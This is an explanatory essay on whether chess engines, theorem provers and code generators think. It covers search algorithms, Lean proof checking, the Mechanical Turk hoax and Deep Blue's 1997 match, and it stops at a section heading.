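# Do chess programs, theorem provers and code generators think? Seeming intelligent and being intelligent

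## What the question asks, and how the three kinds of program work

A chess engine chooses moves, a theorem prover looks for proofs of mathematical statements, and a code generator writes other programs. People have to think to do any of this, but adding a column of figures also takes them some thought, and hardly anyone believes that a pocket calculator has a mind. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed since the first electronic computers about whether the more capable programs think as people do or are like the calculator, and about what could settle the question.

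Before any computer could play a full game of chess, Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory, observed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that people generally suppose skilful chess requires thinking. If a machine played well, they would have to either admit that mechanised thinking exists or narrow their concept of thinking to exclude chess. Researchers in artificial intelligence mostly avoided this choice. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, described its aim as getting machines to do things that would count as intelligent, or would need intelligence, if a person did them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that such descriptions leave open whether an act that shows intelligence in a person also shows it in a machine.

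The same encyclopedia entry gives two rough measures of how intelligent a machine seems. One is whether its work is intellectual or manual, which puts a calculator ahead of an electric carving knife. The other is how much the machine runs by itself, which puts a calculator ahead of an abacus. A program that works on a proof overnight, unattended, ranks above the calculator on both. But the word "think" covers several things, and a program might have some of them without the rest.

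### Four questions in one

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which set the terms of the modern debate, the mathematician Alan Turing considered it dangerous to take the meaning of "think" from common usage, because whether machines think would then be settled by something like an opinion poll. A workable definition is that thinking means working out what to do or believe from what one represents, such as a board, a set of premises or a task description. Thinking in this sense does not have to be good. The philosopher Ned Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that "intelligent" in these debates means something like having thought or reason, which a poor chess player has as surely as a champion. The definition leaves several questions open, including whether a program represents a chessboard or only contains numbers that its programmers read as one.

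The best chess engines play far above any human level, but they choose their moves very differently from people. Shannon reports an experiment by the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot, who asked masters to choose a move while describing their analysis aloud. In one typical case, the master looked at 44 positions. By Shannon's estimate, a machine that examined every line three moves deep for each side would have to evaluate about a billion. This difference in method does not by itself show that engines don't think. Block imagines Martians who talk and trade with us but whose psychological machinery turns out to be quite unlike ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to deny them intelligence for that reason.

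Asking whether a program thinks can mean asking whether it understands, that is, whether it grasps what its symbols or steps are about and why they lead where they do. A student who has memorised a proof can write out every line correctly and still have no idea why it works. McCarthy described the grandmaster-level chess programs of his time as "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", a remark reproduced in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*.

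A program is conscious if it has felt experience. The University of Liverpool's *Brief Introduction to the Philosophy of AI* warns students against rejecting machine intelligence on the ground that a machine would feel nothing, as people often do. That argument works only if nothing can be intelligent without being conscious. Most philosophers do not accept this premise, so anyone who relies on it has to argue for it separately.

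These questions matter partly for moral reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a being's moral and legal standing in European and other traditions depends on its inner states as well as its outward behavior. A being must be rational to suffer betrayal and have feelings to suffer pain. A program that thought but felt nothing might therefore be owed honesty but not relief from suffering. A program that could neither think nor feel would have no claims of its own, even if it played chess very well.

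### How a chess engine chooses a move

The engine stores a position as numbers. In Shannon's scheme, each of the 64 squares holds a whole number from −6 to 6, positive for a white piece, negative for a black one and zero for an empty square. From these numbers the program generates every legal move, then every legal reply to each move, then every answer to each reply. These branching possibilities form a search tree. In a popular version of his paper, *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), Shannon described a part of the program that makes a move "mentally" (his quotation marks). It computes the position the move would produce without changing the actual board.

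A program that could follow the tree to the end of every line would play perfect chess, but no program can. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move and one reply give about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives around 10<sup>120</sup> lines. Shannon calculated that, at a million lines per second, a program would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois estimate that even Blue Waters, a supercomputer capable of about 13 quadrillion operations per second, could search only about 11 moves ahead, when usually neither side has won yet.

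So the engine stops at some depth and estimates. An evaluation function is a rule, or a trained network, that gives a position a number for how good it is. The one that Shannon offered as an illustration amounts to scoring each side separately and subtracting Black's score from White's. The score of one side is:

score = m − 0.5w + 0.1v

Here m is the total value of the side's pieces, with 200 for the king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn; w is the number of weaknesses among its pawns (doubled, backward or isolated ones); and v is the number of legal moves it has. The king is worth 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, and the sides are otherwise equal, the formula gives 5 − 3 = 2, an advantage of about two pawns. Four extra legal moves for White would raise that to 2.4. The piece values, apart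 from the king's, were already standard in the chess literature, but the weights for pawn weaknesses and legal moves were Shannon's own rough estimates.

This kind of estimate is badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. When White's queen has just taken Black's, White is a queen ahead, but Black is about to recapture. Shannon therefore wanted the program to follow captures and checks until the position settled, and only then apply the formula.

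The program then uses the scores at the edge of the tree to choose the move at its root. Suppose it has two moves, A and B, and looks one reply ahead, with higher scores better for the program. The opponent's replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 5, and the replies to B lead to positions worth 1 and 9. A competent opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 1. The program therefore plays A, even though B could lead to the 9. This rule, called minimax, takes the minimum over the opponent's replies and then the maximum over the program's own moves.

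max( min(3, 5), min(1, 9) ) = max(3, 1) = 3

On a deeper tree the program alternates the two operations, working back from the furthest positions to the present one.

The program can also skip some of the work. Once it has valued A at 3 and found a reply worth 1 under B, it doesn't need to evaluate the other reply. The opponent can hold B to at most 1 whatever the other reply is worth, so A is better. Alpha–beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. As Saylor Academy's *The Alpha Beta Pruning Algorithm* describes it, the program keeps a running record of the best value found so far for each side and drops any branch that cannot improve on either. The value at the root is the same as a full search would give.

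How much this saves depends on the order in which the program examines positions. If it had examined the 9 first, it would have had to evaluate the 1 as well. *Alpha-beta pruning* (Cafiero, 2026) explains that the work of a full search grows as b<sup>d</sup>, where b is the number of moves available at each turn and d is the depth. With ideal ordering, pruning cuts that to roughly b<sup>d/2</sup>, so the program can search about twice as deep with the same effort.

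Today's strongest engine, the open-source program Stockfish, keeps this structure. *AlphaDeepChess*, a university project that built its own engine on the same method, notes that Stockfish still relies on alpha–beta search. Its evaluation, however, has changed. In version 16.1, according to release notes on Lichess, the developers replaced the last of the handwritten formula with neural networks. A neural network is a large array of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output, and those numbers are set by training rather than by a programmer. For version 19, released in 2026, the Stockfish team trained on hundreds of billions of positions, scored by a network from Leela, a rival engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Stockfish 19 regularly wins the engine championships, but it is a narrow system, competent only at chess. It cannot play draughts or explain a move in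 words.

### How a theorem prover finds a proof

Proof search applies the same idea to logic. Axioms and earlier results replace the starting position, rules of inference replace legal moves, and the statement to prove replaces checkmate. A machine can do this because many valid inferences depend only on the form of the sentences. The University of Liverpool notes describe a machine that detects the patterns "P or Q" and "not-P" and then prints Q. The inference is sound whatever P and Q stand for, so the machine needs no information about either.

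Suppose a theorem prover is given four statements, "P or Q", "not-P", "Q implies R" and "S implies R", and has to prove R. Working backwards from R, it finds that proving either S or Q would be enough. S doesn't follow from the given statements, so the program abandons that branch and tries Q, which follows from "P or Q" and "not-P". The finished proof runs forwards, deriving Q from those two statements and then R from Q.

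This tree has no opponent, so the program doesn't need minimax and only has to find one complete branch. But the task is harder than chess in another way. A prover can use any theorem in its library and introduce intermediate statements of its own, so the number of possible next steps has no useful limit. Early programs had some success with hand-written rules of thumb. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described in 1957, proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Later programs used neural networks for guidance instead. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe three stages in *Numina-Lean-Agent*. The first neural provers predicted the next proof step and explored alternatives with an explicit tree search, their successors wrote whole proofs in one go, and the dominant systems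 now are agents, meaning language models that work in a loop with other programs.

The process ends with a proof checker, a separate program that verifies every step of a formally written proof. In Lean, the best-known checker, a small trusted core called the kernel must approve every proof. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, so Lean's users export important proofs and run them through other, independently written checkers, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. When AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, Breitner wrote a checker with a formal proof about its own behaviour.

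On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model, according to a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later on four grounds: the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves that exact statement, and several independent checkers accept the exported proof. Only the first requires human judgement about what the symbols mean; the others can be checked mechanically.

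A checker's error messages can guide the search, in addition to its final verdict on the result. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a basic version of this arrangement. A general-purpose language model proposes Lean code, a compiler tests it, and the model revises the code using the errors, along with notes saved from earlier rounds. The compiler also rejects code containing "sorry", which Lean users write to mark a gap. Code that passes goes to a second model for review.

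Liu and colleagues went further and used no specialised prover. They connected Claude Code, a general agent for writing software, to Lean and a few other tools, and gave it the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. It solved all twelve. The system solved four problems when it had Lean but lacked the tool for working out solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and eleven when it had both. The last problem took 34 hours, and the system solved it only after the team had it split off a difficult intermediate result and handle it separately. On one problem, revising a solution after criticism led to a complete proof within five rounds, while starting afresh each time had not produced one after ten. A single problem is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result fits the way most current provers work.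 The survey in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) lists many systems built around feeding Lean's error messages back to a model.

### How a code generator writes a program

Programs that write programs are older than language models. In rule-based program synthesis, a person supplies a specification, and the synthesiser searches for a program that meets it, using a fixed set of operations and rules for combining them. Suppose the specification is two examples: 2 should give 5, and 3 should give 7. The synthesiser might try "add 3", which fits only the first example, and later reach "double and add 1", which fits both. This is tree search again, over expressions instead of board positions. It works well for small programs in restricted languages but slows down on large ones, because the number of combinations grows very quickly, as it does in chess.

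Most code generators are now language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. Given some text, the network computes a probability for each possible next fragment. The system picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. Program code is text, so a network trained on enough of it can continue a description of a task with code that performs the task. Developers usually train these models further on tasks with checkable answers, adjusting the network to make successful attempts more likely.

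Code written in a single pass often contains mistakes, so a coding agent runs what it writes. A model asked for a function that finds the median of a list might write code that sorts the list and returns the middle entry. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, this code returns 3 instead of 2.5, because a list of even length has no single middle entry. The agent sends the failed test back to the model as text, and the model's next draft averages the two central values. In a large project the agent may go through hundreds of such rounds, opening files, running tests and changing its earlier work. Provers use the same loop, which is why Liu and colleagues could turn a coding agent into a prover with so little alteration. However, tests are a weaker check than a proof checker, because they cover only the cases that someone wrote down, while a proof checker covers every case that the theorem does.

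The three kinds of program now differ in how general they are. When philosophers took up the question in the mid-twentieth century, all the candidates were narrow, and "it can only play chess" was a fair description of a chess machine, as it still is. But the strongest provers and code generators of 2026 are general language models using tools, and the same network that proves a lemma can discuss the proof, translate a letter or write a game. An argument based on narrowness may therefore be sound for Stockfish but not apply to Claude, and one based on fluent conversation may apply only to Claude.

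### Appearance and mechanism

A system's appearance is everything an observer can see of it from outside, such as its moves, proofs, code and answers, including those it would give to inputs that nobody has tried. Its mechanism is the inner process that produces them. Shannon noted that a machine could in principle play chess without searching, by using a "dictionary" that lists every possible position with the move to make in it. Nobody will build one, because there are about 10<sup>43</sup> positions. But if someone filled such a dictionary with the moves that a particular search program would choose, the two machines would play identical chess, and no game against them could reveal which one was comparing consequences and which was looking up entries.

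Much of the dispute is about whether that difference could matter to thinking. Block calls the view that it can "psychologism". On this view, two systems might match in all their actual and potential behaviour, yet one be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because of how each processes information. The contrast between "weak" and "strong" AI is similar. Weak AI is the claim that machines can act intelligently, and strong AI is the further claim that such acts can be real intelligence.

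We understand some parts of today's programs better than others. Anyone can read Stockfish's search procedure in its source code, but the numbers in its evaluation network came from training, and no programmer can point to a line that sets out how to evaluate a weak king. Language models have far larger networks and no handwritten chess-style search to read. They often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they use that text to compute the words that follow. An observer can read the text, but the calculation that produces each word remains inside the network.

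There are four positions on whether these programs think. The first is that a program thinks if it does well at tasks people can do only by thinking. The second is that the programs are tools and the people who build and use them do the thinking, just as the clerk, not the abacus, does the thinking in a sum. The third is that it depends on the inner process, so a program that searches for an answer might think while one that only looks it up does not. The fourth is that the dispute is about a word, because once we know what a program produces and how it works, the only thing left to decide is how broadly to use the verb "think".

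## Chess machines and their observers, from the Turk to Deep Blue

Anyone who believes that a machine's inner process determines whether it thinks has to find out what that process is. A person playing chess against a machine sees little except its moves, and observers have been trying to infer the mechanism from them for two and a half centuries. They have often been wrong, and their best evidence usually came from outside the game.

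### The Turk

Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian nobleman and official in Vienna, first showed his chess-playing automaton at Schönbrunn Palace in 1770. A life-sized figure in Ottoman robes, later known as the Turk, sat behind a wooden cabinet with a chessboard on top. Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors to show the audience clockwork and empty space, then closed them and invited a challenger. The figure moved the pieces with its left arm and put a piece back if an opponent moved it illegally. It won most of its games, including ones against Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon. Johann Maelzel, a Bavarian musician and showman, bought it after Kempelen's death and eventually took it to America, where a fire destroyed it in 1854.

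A chess player hid inside the Turk's cabinet. The visible clockwork and the drawer reached only a third of the way back, which left room behind them for the player, who sat on a sliding seat. When the presenter opened one set of doors, the player slid away from them, and the moving seat brought dummy machinery into his place. The presenter opened the doors in a fixed order, so the audience saw every part of the cabinet that they thought could hide someone, but never all at once.

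With the doors shut, the player followed the game from underneath by candlelight. Each piece had a magnet in its base that attracted a small magnet on a string below its square, so he could tell which piece had moved and where. He then moved a pointer over his own pegboard, and a linkage copied the movement to the Turk's arm.

Spectators' explanations depended a good deal on what they already believed about machines. Those who thought a mechanism could do elaborate mental work were ready to credit the automaton with intelligence, while religious and humanist observers tended to look for a hidden player. One old lady hid in a window seat from the evil spirit she believed possessed the machine. Philip Thicknesse, an English sceptic, insisted there was a child in the cabinet. Others suspected magnets, and Kempelen let them place a large one beside the board. It had no effect, which seemed to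 rule magnets out, but the automaton did rely on them, and Kempelen had positioned its internal magnets so that outside ones would not disturb them.

### Poe's case for a hidden man

Edgar Allan Poe went to Maelzel's exhibition of the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, several times and published his solution in April 1836. In his essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (reprinted in Pollin 1997, *April 1836 (Texts)*), he set out to prove that the Turk was not a "pure machine". He complained that many able people thought it was.

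Poe's first argument starts from Charles Babbage's calculating machine, which could compute and print navigation tables without help. Poe thought this was possible because each step of a calculation follows inevitably from the one before, so an engineer can arrange the parts to go through the steps in order. Chess, he wrote, has "no determinate progression". No move necessarily follows from any other, different spectators would advise different moves, and the opponent's free choices would disrupt any fixed sequence. Poe concluded that a mind must be regulating the Turk, and he believed he could prove this mathematically.

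He was right that nobody can fix the course of a chess game in advance, but a machine doesn't need to. It can treat each of the opponent's moves as new data and work out a reply from the current position. If it uses a rule such as minimax, its reply follows from the position as inevitably as a total follows from a column of figures. Good players might disagree about the move, but the rule only has to pick one.

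Poe's picture of a calculating machine was already going out of date. Ashford (2017) points out in *The Mechanical Turk* that Babbage had moved on to the Analytical Engine, a design that took its instructions from punched cards and could in principle have run a chess program. Ada Lovelace published her notes explaining how far it went beyond arithmetic in 1843. Ashford suspects that Poe had heard of the engine before then, because his story *The Murders in the Rue Morgue* (1841) no longer treated chess as beyond calculation. Poe now wrote that good chess was mostly a matter of attention and memory, and he kept the word "analysis" for the skill of entering into an opponent's mind.

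Poe's second argument is that the Turk sometimes lost, whereas a pure machine "would always win". He reasoned that an inventor who discovered the principle by which a machine can play chess could extend it to make the machine win a game, and extend it further to make the machine win every game. He thought beating all opponents would be no harder in principle than beating one. Kempelen was therefore unlikely to have built a machine that won only some of its games, and Poe concluded from the Turk's defeats that it was not a machine.

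Poe was partly right, since a perfect program would use the same minimax rule that a weak one applies to a few moves. But he overlooked how much computation it would take to extend the principle. The full tree of moves is far too large to search, so every real program relies on estimates and can lose. Even perfect play might not guarantee a win, because a game between two perfect players could end in a draw.

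Both of Poe's premises were false, but he was right that a man was hidden in the box. His list of seventeen observations included better evidence, which did not depend on the nature of chess. William Schlumberger travelled with Maelzel, supposedly to help pack the automata, and nobody ever saw him during a game. When he fell ill in Richmond, the exhibitions stopped. Maelzel sometimes changed the order in which he opened the doors, but never in a way that would have exposed a man moving about inside as Poe imagined. The Turk rolled its eyes only when its next move was obvious, and Poe inferred that the man inside was too busy to work the eyes when the position was difficult. Historians now list Schlumberger among the chess masters who operated the Turk.

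Poe also described an experiment. A slight movement below the Turk's left shoulder always preceded the arm's movement by about two seconds. If the opponent, who sat at a separate table, took back his move when the shoulder moved, the arm stayed still, although Maelzel had his back turned and had changed nothing on the Turk's own board. Poe took this as proof that someone inside could see the opponent's table, and he guessed that the man looked out through gauze in the figure's chest. His account is hard to reconcile with the magnets, which let the player follow only the board above his head. Either Poe misdescribed the test or the player had another source of information.

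Poe had explained how easily people make this kind of mistake. An earlier essayist had described in detail how a man might shift the partitions inside the cabinet, and Poe objected that there could be "an infinity of other methods" with the same result. The objection also applies to Poe's own explanation involving gauze. Nobody published a full account of the mechanism until 1857, when the machine no longer existed.

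Poe's two arguments about chess would have led him to conclude, wrongly, that a real chess machine also had a man inside. The evidence about Schlumberger would not have misled him in the same way, because a real machine can keep playing while its attendant is ill.

### El Ajedrecista, a machine that really played

Other showmen copied the Turk's trick with Mephisto and Ajeeb, two later chess "automatons" that also relied on concealed human players, according to the reference article *El Ajedrecista*. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built El Ajedrecista ("The Chess Player"), which played without a hidden human, and he exhibited it in Paris in 1914. It played only one type of endgame, with a white king and rook against its human opponent's lone black king. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The Chess Player*, he wanted a machine that could respond appropriately to moves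 its opponent had chosen freely, something Poe had thought impossible.

The first version had an upright board and plug-in pieces, which Engadget (2014) compares to the jacks on an operator's switchboard. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the white king started on a8, the rook on b7, and the black king on any square below the top two ranks (rows). Electrical sensors detected the opponent's move, and mechanical arms made the reply.

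People learn this checkmate without much trouble, but McShane, who describes the machine's method in *The Spectator*, remarks that it is hard to define precisely enough for a machine. The rules treat the a, b and c files, or columns, as one zone and the f, g and h files as another. On each turn the machine in effect applied the first of these rules that fitted the position:

1. If the black king is in the same zone as the rook, move the rook to the opposite side of the board.
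2. If the rook is more than one rank above the black king, move the rook down one rank.
3. If the white king is more than two ranks above the black king, move the white king down one rank.
4. If the kings are an odd number of files apart, move the rook one square sideways.
5. If they are an even number of files apart, but not on the same file, move the white king one file towards the black king.
6. If they are on the same file, move the rook down one rank, giving check.

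The rook controls the rank above the black king, so the king cannot cross it. When the two kings face each other and the rook gives check, the white king guards the squares above, so the black king has to go down a rank. If it is already on the bottom rank, it has nowhere to go and the check is mate. The odd-looking fourth rule passes the turn to the opponent. The rook moves sideways and still controls the same rank, but the black king now has to move, which changes the distance between the kings.

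Suppose the white king is on f3, the rook on a2 and the black king on e1. The kings are one file apart, so the machine moves the rook to b2. The black king can go only to f1 or d1. If it goes to f1, the kings face each other, and the rook mates on b1. If it goes to d1, the kings are two files apart, and the white king moves to e3. If the black king then returns to e1, the rook mates on b1. If it goes to c1 instead, it attacks the rook but also enters the rook's zone, so by the first rule the rook crosses to the h file and the game continues.

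The method often takes longer than necessary, but the Chess Programming Wiki reports that it could win in fewer than 50 moves against any defence. El Ajedrecista fits Poe's idea of a pure machine in one respect, since it always won. It won because Torres Quevedo had chosen an already winning endgame that was simple enough for a handful of rules, which nobody could have extended to a whole game.

El Ajedrecista did far less than the Turk had appeared to do, but it played without a hidden human operator. Torres Quevedo claimed only that it could play this endgame, and anyone who opened the case would have found the circuits that chose the moves. Even so, people describe it as if it did more. Engadget says it was "making judgment calls" on each turn, although the position and the rules left it only one move.

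### Deep Blue against Kasparov

By 1997 chess computers were commonplace, but it was still unclear whether one could beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. IBM built Deep Blue to do it. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a supercomputer whose 30 processors controlled 480 chips that Hsu had designed for chess. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The whole system sustained about 200 million positions a second, or close to 40 billion for each move.

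Deep Blue used tree search and alpha–beta pruning, as most chess programs do, and divided the work between software and chips. In a 12-ply search (a ply is one move by one player), one processor searched the first four plies, all 30 processors searched the next four, and the chips searched the last four. When the moves were forcing, as in a series of checks, the software could follow a line for about 40 plies.

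Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996. The score was level after four games, but he had identified the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. The team concluded that speed was not enough. For the rematch they put more chess knowledge onto the chips and made the weights in the evaluation function adjustable, to correct faults as they appeared. Hsu says openly that they changed those weights between games. People therefore influenced how Deep Blue played during the match, although the search chose the moves within each game.

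Deep Blue won the six-game rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth in only 19 moves. The Independent's *Chess* traces that defeat to Kasparov's seventh move, when he fell into a known trap because he had forgotten to play a bishop move first.

The second game caused the lasting argument. Kasparov was used to setting traps for computers and expected Deep Blue to fall for one, his aide Mig Greengard explains in Foo's radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014). He thought any computer would play its queen to b6 on move 37 to win a pawn. Deep Blue instead played its bishop to e4, a quiet move that kept its advantage and gave him no counterplay. Later it made a mistake that would have let him draw. Kasparov, convinced that he was losing and that such a machine would never allow a draw, missed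 the chance and resigned. Greengard says Kasparov could not understand how something could "play like God, then play like an idiot in the same game".

TIME reports that Kasparov was sure the IBM team had cheated and suspected that a person had stepped in. IBM's *Deep Blue* also quotes him as saying that he had seen "something similar to an artificial intellect". IBM added to the suspicion by refusing a rematch and dismantling the machine, and according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, it released the detailed logs only after that. When people asked Maelzel whether the Turk was a pure machine, he always replied that he would say nothing about it, and Poe took his silence as a sign of guilt. Poe was right about Maelzel, but secrecy is weaker evidence against a company, which may have commercial reasons for it.

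Deep Blue's logs show fairly clearly how it chose the bishop move. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, an online discussion among chess programmers, Hyatt reproduces the entry for move 37. At search depths 9 and 10, Deep Blue ranked the queen move first, with scores of 53 and then 55. At depth 11 the queen move's score fell to 32, and Deep Blue switched to the bishop move, which scored 37. It ran out of time shortly afterwards and played the bishop move. Hyatt then ran Crafty, a chess program he wrote, on the same position using an ordinary computer. Crafty also started with the queen move, found a problem with it at greater depth, and switched to the bishop move after about half a minute.

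Even if IBM had doctored the log, that would not explain Crafty's result. This result removes the reason for suspecting that someone intervened in 1997, which was that no computer would choose that move, though it doesn't prove that nobody did. On Hyatt's analysis, the queen move didn't even win a pawn, and Kasparov had calculated less accurately than his opponent.

### The move that came from a bug

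A different explanation became popular after the statistician Nate Silver published *The Signal and the Noise* in 2012. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, had told Silver that a programming error caused a puzzling move in the match. This was Deep Blue's last move in the first game, which Kasparov won. Finley, writing in *Wired*, confused it with the move in another game that had made Kasparov suspect human help, and TIME repeated the mistake.

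There is good evidence that the bug existed. Foo also interviewed Campbell, who told her that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong a lost game when it switched at the last second to a very bad one. Hsu had already given much the same account in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, which another member quotes in Hyatt's discussion. On move 44 Deep Blue moved a rook to d1, losing at once, when it should have moved it to f5. The same fault, connected with how the program managed its time, had made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game. A colleague fixed it the night after the first game, so it could hardly have caused the bishop move in the second. Hyatt at first dismissed the whole story, but he accepted that the bug was real after checking the book.

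It is much less certain that the bug affected Kasparov. Silver argued that it did, and Boyd quotes Silver's view that Kasparov took the strange move for "a sign of superior intelligence". Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. His theory is that Kasparov came to overestimate the machine and so missed the draw in the next game, but he told Foo that he didn't know whether this was true. Greengard, with Kasparov's permission, passed on Kasparov's reply that the idea was ridiculous and the move had no effect on him. Kasparov had reasons to deny it, but nobody else was in a position to know, so the claim is best treated as a guess.

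The Turk's audiences and Kasparov both judged the play by what they thought a machine could do. The audiences of the 1780s overestimated machines and believed one was playing when a hidden man was. In 1997 Kasparov suspected that a person was secretly helping Deep Blue, because he underestimated what a machine could do. Poe also underestimated machines, and he was right about the Turk only because no machine of his time could play chess.

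### Automata and the tradition of illusion

The computer scientists Noel and Amanda Sharkey argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Magic* (2006) that automata belong to a tradition of illusion. Natural magic is an old name for producing marvels by natural means unknown to the audience. Poe took his examples of other automata from a book on the subject, David Brewster's *Letters on Natural Magic*. One was a mechanical magician made by a M. Maillardet. A spectator chose one of twenty medallions with questions on them and put it in a drawer. The figure rose, consulted a book as if thinking hard and struck the wall with its wand, and two doors opened to reveal a suitable answer.

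No one was hiding inside the magician. Its machinery matched the answer to the question, like a small lookup table, but the consultation of the book was only for show. The Sharkeys' description therefore fits some genuine machines as well as frauds like the Turk. It fits El Ajedrecista less well, because the success of Torres Quevedo's machine didn't depend on deceiving anyone, though it might have impressed a spectator who didn't know how limited it was.

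The case that Deep Blue's intelligence was an illusion rests on how people reacted to it. Ashford accepts that it has nothing in common technically with the Turk, but calls it "no less a conjuring-trick" in one respect, because people wanted to see a mind in it and overrated what it had done. He finds the same effect in an early experiment of Turing's, in which a weak chess player had to tell whether his opponent was another weak player or someone carrying out the instructions of a chess program. Turing remarked that playing such a machine gave "a definite feeling" of being up against something alive. Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue, says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that at first glance it looks like intelligence, even though "you're doing things very stupidly".

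The feeling that a chess machine is thinking can be mistaken even when the machine really plays the chess. People stopped crediting the Turk with its moves once they knew that a man in the cabinet was choosing them, but knowing about Deep Blue's 480 chips does not reduce the credit it deserves for its games. It won them by finding better moves than Kasparov, or at least by making fewer serious mistakes, and anyone who suspected human help was giving it too little credit. The only possible illusion was the belief that Deep Blue was thinking, and calling that belief an illusion assumes that a search of this kind is not thought. People who knew how the machine worked disagreed about this. The computer scientist Drew McDermott judged it a little bit intelligent, while another computer scientist, David Gelernter, called the idea that it had a mind absurd.

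## The view that performing the task is thinking

McDermott's verdict on Deep Blue is a cautious version of the view that performing the task is enough for thinking. People who hold this view don't claim that the machine works as a brain does, but they say its achievement still counts even if the mechanism is unfamiliar or unimpressive.

### Simon's definition

Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the Logic Theorist, defined an act as intelligent if it accomplishes something we would call intelligent if a human accomplished it. He wrote that he knew a friend was intelligent because the friend played pretty good chess or could keep a car on the road. He concluded that a computer that played chess better than all but about 200 people in the world was intelligent, and so was Navlab, an early self-driving vehicle. The computer scientist Raj Reddy quoted Simon's definition in 1996, and Mark Halpern reproduces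 it in *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis.

McCarthy and Minsky had left open whether an act that would be intelligent in a person is really intelligent in a machine. Simon said that it is. In 1995 he wrote that computers had already been thinking for 35 years, a remark quoted in *Will AI Succeed?*

The definition treats people and machines alike. We take a friend's good chess move as evidence of thought without examining his brain, so anyone who doesn't accept the same move as evidence of thought in a computer needs a reason. One reason is that we know people generally play good chess by thinking, because we play it ourselves and can ask others how they do it. The friend's move is evidence of thought partly because of this background knowledge, which we don't automatically have about a machine.

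Simon could reply that "intelligent" has no other usable meaning, so the move can't be evidence of anything further. But he also used the word more broadly. In his talk *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, he explained that the inventors of the term "artificial intelligence" had in mind the faculty that enables us to think and learn. A faculty produces acts, and two different faculties might produce the same ones.

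### McDermott on Deep Blue

A year before Deep Blue's victory, McDermott had told his students that computers were many years away from challenging the best human players. After the match he wrote *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), and a shorter version appeared in *The New York Times*. He was answering commentators who said the machine showed no intelligence at all, because it searched millions of lines "blindly" and didn't understand the position.

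McDermott thought that people who denied Deep Blue was thinking were assuming that intelligent behaviour must come from intelligent steps. But any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller operations that are not themselves intelligent. A single neuron, for example, shows no intelligence. If anyone ever builds a truly intelligent computer, its computations will look as mindless as Deep Blue's.

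The commentators were also sure that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second. McDermott agreed that they probably don't, but asked how anyone knew. People are unaware of most of what their brains do. This also limits De Groot's experiment, since a master who thinks aloud can report only the positions he is aware of considering.

McDermott asked readers to suppose that much of a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions he has studied. The right one "just occurs" to him, and we call this insight. If a program did the same, we could see it working through all 10,000 positions, and the method would look laborious. McDermott argued that if the program and the grandmaster arrive at essentially the same results, and the grandmaster's results are intelligent, then the program's are intelligent too.

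McDermott also wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. This is a good answer to anyone whose only complaint is that the machine's method differs from ours, but it doesn't show that every method counts as thinking. Everyone agrees that what matters in flying is staying up in the air, which we can observe. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is also a matter of results, and critics of the performance view point out that a large enough lookup table would get the same results without reasoning.

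Besides citing Deep Blue's results, McDermott noted that chess masters could read a log of its computations and follow it perfectly well. He wrote that giving Kasparov the logs during the match would have been like bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his own team. This evidence about the mechanism supports McDermott's case better than the match score does, because it shows that the machine was weighing the same kinds of consequences that a human analyst would.

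The essay is less clear about how much intelligence Deep Blue had. Early on, McDermott agrees that the machine is "not actually intelligent", because it is so narrow that it couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. By the end he calls it a "little bit" intelligent, with a great deal of knowledge about a very narrow area. The two remarks are consistent only if the first means just that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence.

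### Predicting a move from beliefs and goals

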